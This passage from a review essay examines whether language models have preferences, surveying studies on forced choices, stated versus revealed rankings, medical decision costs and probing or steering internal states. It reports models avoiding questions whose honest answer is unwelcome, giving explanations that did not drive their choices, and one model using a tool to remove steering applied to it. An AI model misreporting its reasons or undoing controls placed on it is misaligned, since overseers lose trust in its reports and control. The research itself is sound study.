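This is the Boltzmann-rational formula for two options, with an extra term α for any habit of picking whichever option comes first. They defined the strength of a model's preferences as the average distance of these probabilities from one half, leaving out α. The score ranges from 0, for a model indifferent between all options, to 0.5, for a model certain of every choice. They measured coherence by counting how often three options formed a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

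More capable models had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. For the questions, a general index of capability had a correlation of −0.67 with circularity and 0.51 with preference strength. For the professional tasks, its correlation with strength was 0.55.

Some of the circular choices came from the order of the options. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model from Meta, favoured the first of two professional tasks so strongly that, if both were equally attractive, it would have picked the first 257 times for every time it picked the second. Since Wang and colleagues randomised the order, a model that always picked the first option would produce circles as often as one that chose at random, whatever else it preferred. When they excluded the models with the strongest order habits, the correlation for circles weakened only to −0.60 for questions, but it weakened to −0.25 for professional tasks,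 and that remaining correlation could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because a model that chooses in circles is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair if the aim is to describe behaviour, but part of the trend may show only that better models are less affected by the order.

The models' preferences were often surprising. Models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing crossword clues. They avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. One set of questions was the favourite of nearly all the models. Wang and colleagues had used a language model to write these questions to fit essays that models wrote when free to write anything. This suggests that free writing and choosing reflect the same tastes, though people wrote the other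 questions, and that difference might also have affected the choices.

The models broadly agreed in how they ranked types of question, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models, but agreed less about professional work, where the median was 0.53. According to Wang and colleagues, *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) found that every model tested was averse to risk, but to very different degrees.

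Wang and colleagues compare their method to economic experiments that pay people according to their choices. We already know that people want money, so paying them gives them a reason to choose carefully. But having to convert 80 temperatures gives a model such a reason only if it cares which task it does, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. Researchers could test this directly by offering the same pairs of tasks with and without the requirement to do the chosen one.

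### Letting a model decline to choose

A model that is forced to choose will appear to have a preference even if it has none. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, therefore let 24 models answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They compared the models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They got the stated ranking by asking which of two values mattered more, and the revealed ranking from the models' choices in 3,000 invented dilemmas where values conflicted. Wang and colleagues would not call these choices revealed preferences, because the dilemmas are hypothetical. They make the same objection to *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025), which compared models' responses to general questions with their responses to specific stories, such as one in which the model controls a runaway trolley.

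The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings.

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Forced choice | Much higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

When models could decline, they did so on at least 48 per cent of the questions about values. They presumably had firmer views on the remaining comparisons, and those views predicted their choices in the dilemmas. More capable models also showed better agreement between views and choices, but only in the middle row, where the correlation with capability was 0.58.

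The last row is weak evidence on whether models contradict themselves, because the correlation may rest on very few choices. Mahajan and colleagues left out every answer in which a model declined. If a model declined 98 per cent of the dilemmas, 60 choices would remain to rank 16 values, which form 120 pairs. The better conclusion is that many models have no complete ranking of these values, and that when forced to choose between values they have not ranked, they answer on some other basis.

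"Depends" may also be the right answer. Whether privacy matters more than truthfulness presumably varies with whose privacy it is and what effects telling the truth would have. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before it faced the dilemmas. This often reduced agreement between the ranking and the model's choices, and did so consistently for Anthropic's Claude models. If the ranking were a good summary of what guided those choices, including it in the instructions should not have reduced agreement.

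Estimates of what a model would pay also depend on how the question is asked. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred how much models would pay for features and found that rephrasing the questions made the estimates vary widely. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of models that make bookings, found that changing the format altered how strongly a model's choices favoured one option, and therefore the implied amounts of money, but not the direction of its preferences. The business students' prices for keyboards and trackballs showed a similar pattern.

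### Decisions and the reasons models report

A person who knows her own preferences should be able to describe them. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could describe theirs for medical decisions. In four areas of diagnosis, including heart disease and fever in children, a model read a case and either diagnosed the illness, ruled it out or deferred the decision.

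Suppose that a false alarm has a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 5 and deferring a loss of 0.5. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 5p for ruling it out and 0.5 for deferring. The policy with the lowest expected loss is to rule out the illness when p is below 10 per cent, diagnose it when p is above 50 per cent, and defer in between. If a model reported that a missed illness was 20 times as bad as a false alarm but still ruled out illnesses to which it assigned a probability of 8 per cent, its decisions would not match its report.

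Yamin and colleagues looked for the costs that best explained each model's decisions. The same decision can reflect different costs if the model's beliefs differ, just as the two Eves took the same gamble for opposite reasons. So they asked each model separately for the probability of illness. They also asked what costs it would use, and counted how many of its decisions the inferred costs and the stated costs would each have produced.

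| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs had an advantage, because Yamin and colleagues chose them to match the decisions. In some areas, the models also deferred almost every time, which is easy to predict with a low cost for deferring. But neither point explains why the reported costs did so badly. The models tended to exaggerate how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. Asking the models about a particular case instead of the whole area did not reliably help.

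The last column bears on mentalism. Yamin and colleagues added to the prompt the probability that the same model had given in a separate conversation. This substantially changed the models' implied costs, although telling someone what she already thinks shouldn't change how much she minds missing an illness. The models deferred less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. Supplying the true probability had a similar effect. When Yamin and colleagues predicted the benefit of supplying the true probability by assuming that only beliefs would change, their predictions correlated at −0.26 with the actual benefit. When they let the costs change too, the correlation was 0.75.

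Within one version of the prompt, beliefs and costs often described the decisions well, but no single set of costs accounted for the decisions across versions. This is hard to reconcile with a stored preference that works separately from belief.

### Reading and altering an internal state

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for preferences inside two open-weight models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had the models choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and used the choices to assign each task a utility. They then fitted a *probe*, which predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of the model's activations as it finishes reading the task.

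For tasks the probe had not seen, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. It still did well on topics left out of the fitting, and better than a similar probe on a separate model that only encodes text. This suggests that it was detecting more than a task's topic.

A better test is to change what the model prefers while keeping the task the same. Normally, the probe gave harmless tasks higher scores than harmful ones. When instructions told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe gave the harmful tasks higher scores, while the comparison probe did not reverse. When the instructions said "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese changed in line with Gemma's choices.

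Gilg and colleagues then *steered* Gemma, adding the probe's direction to its activations for one task and subtracting it for the other. Depending on the sign and strength of the steering, the probability of choosing the steered task ranged from about 0.01 to 0.99. Random directions had no effect. The probe's direction also controlled the choices of six other characters. On most definitions, a state that both predicts and controls choices is a good candidate for what a functionalist would call a preference.

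But the same steering had no such effect on Qwen. The shared part of the representation was also limited, since the probe's scores correlated at only 0.24 with the evil character's preferences. The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues had fitted it only to choices between tasks.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, found a similar overlap in a smaller Qwen model. They asked it to support or oppose statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option", and separately to rate them from 0 to 9. One direction in the activations accounted for most of the difference between support and opposition. The directions from the two formats had a correlation of 0.76, and steering along the support-or-oppose direction also changed the ratings.

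A reflective model predicts this when someone changes the latent variable, much as turning on the heating raises the readings on all three thermometers. But the same direction was almost perfectly aligned with one that separated true statements about the alphabet from false ones. If something in Ana made her say yes to tea, yes to coffee and yes to "a comes before b", we wouldn't call it a preference for tea. Steering also shifted choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but had no detectable effect on choices between neutral words like "apple" and "banana".

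The experiments also give a reason to distrust models' explanations. When Lu and colleagues steered the model towards a false answer about alphabetical order, it often gave an argument for that answer. For example, it defended the claim that "ice" comes before "house" by writing that "i" comes before "h". A model's stated reasons can therefore agree with its choice because the same state produced both, even if the reasons played no part in the choice.

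In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) varied a model's internal state without changing the text it read. In the main design, a model wrote several short passages about two "zones" with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2. Berg and Kaiser then had the model process the same text again, and during the passages about one zone only, they steered it along a direction associated with pleasant or unpleasant states. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would continue in.

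Five of the seven models leaned towards a zone after pleasant steering and away from it after unpleasant steering, and stronger steering had a larger effect. The words were identical in every condition, so a reader of the conversation alone could not have predicted these differences. In one family of models with saved copies from each stage of training, the effect was small at first and grew mainly when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

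But the state seems to concern the zone more than the model's own taste for it. Steering affected the model's choice about as much when the passages described visits by someone called Maya as when they described the model's own visits. It also affected the model's predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. On Hausman's account, a judgment that one option is better can be a preference, but it should be the chooser's own judgment, and here the model treated the zone as good for anyone.

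In a further experiment, Berg and Kaiser steered one model and gave it a tool that removed the steering. The model used the tool on about 35 per cent of turns under strong unpleasant steering and about 7 per cent under random steering. In one conversation, it used the tool in the same turn in which it wrote that it had no personal experiences. This statement is compatible with its behaviour, because a system could prefer one state to another without experiencing either. Asking the model which state it would choose would be a fairer test of its reports.

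*AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 study by Ren and colleagues, compared two kinds of report about the same conversations. Models read pairs of transcripts, presented as conversations they had taken part in, and said which had made them happier. They also rated single transcripts from 1 to 7. Williams (2026) reports in *Do bots feel bad?* that the two measures had an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models and agreed more in larger models. Probes in twelve models correctly predicted 82.9 per cent of the comparisons, against 84.6 per cent for utilities fitted to the comparisons themselves.

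Williams argues that such findings leave open what the internal states are. They could be preferences, judgments about what is valuable, beliefs about how a character feels, or part of playing a role. Researchers at Anthropic found directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed its behaviour by steering along them. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) makes the related objection that these directions may stand in for the model's representation of its situation. A direction for desperation, for example, might partly encode that a deadline is close. Steering shows that a direction affects choices, but not what the direction represents.

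### Which notion fits models best

The evidence so far fits weak constructivism best. Models seem to work out an evaluation as they read the options, using tendencies that training has made fairly stable. The evaluation changes when the instructions describe a different character, or even when the prompt repeats the model's own estimate of a probability. But it isn't arbitrary, because choices made in separate conversations form nearly transitive rankings, and different models often have similar preferences.

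Behaviourism works well when the question stays the same. A utility for each task, or three costs for a diagnosis, can summarise hundreds of a model's choices. To cover every prompt, a behaviourist would have to include the wording, the order of the options and the character in the description of each choice. Even then, the summary would leave out the hidden states that changed choices in the experiments by Berg and Kaiser.

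Mentalists have better causal evidence for language models than for people, since researchers have changed an internal state in a model and watched its choices follow. But the evidence supports a temporary evaluation more than a stored ranking, and the state is not clearly specific to preference. The most helpful experiment for mentalists would steer one model's evaluation of a task, then ask the model to choose, rate and price that task in separate conversations. If all three answers moved together while the model's factual judgments stayed the same, there would be good reason to think a single preference produced them.
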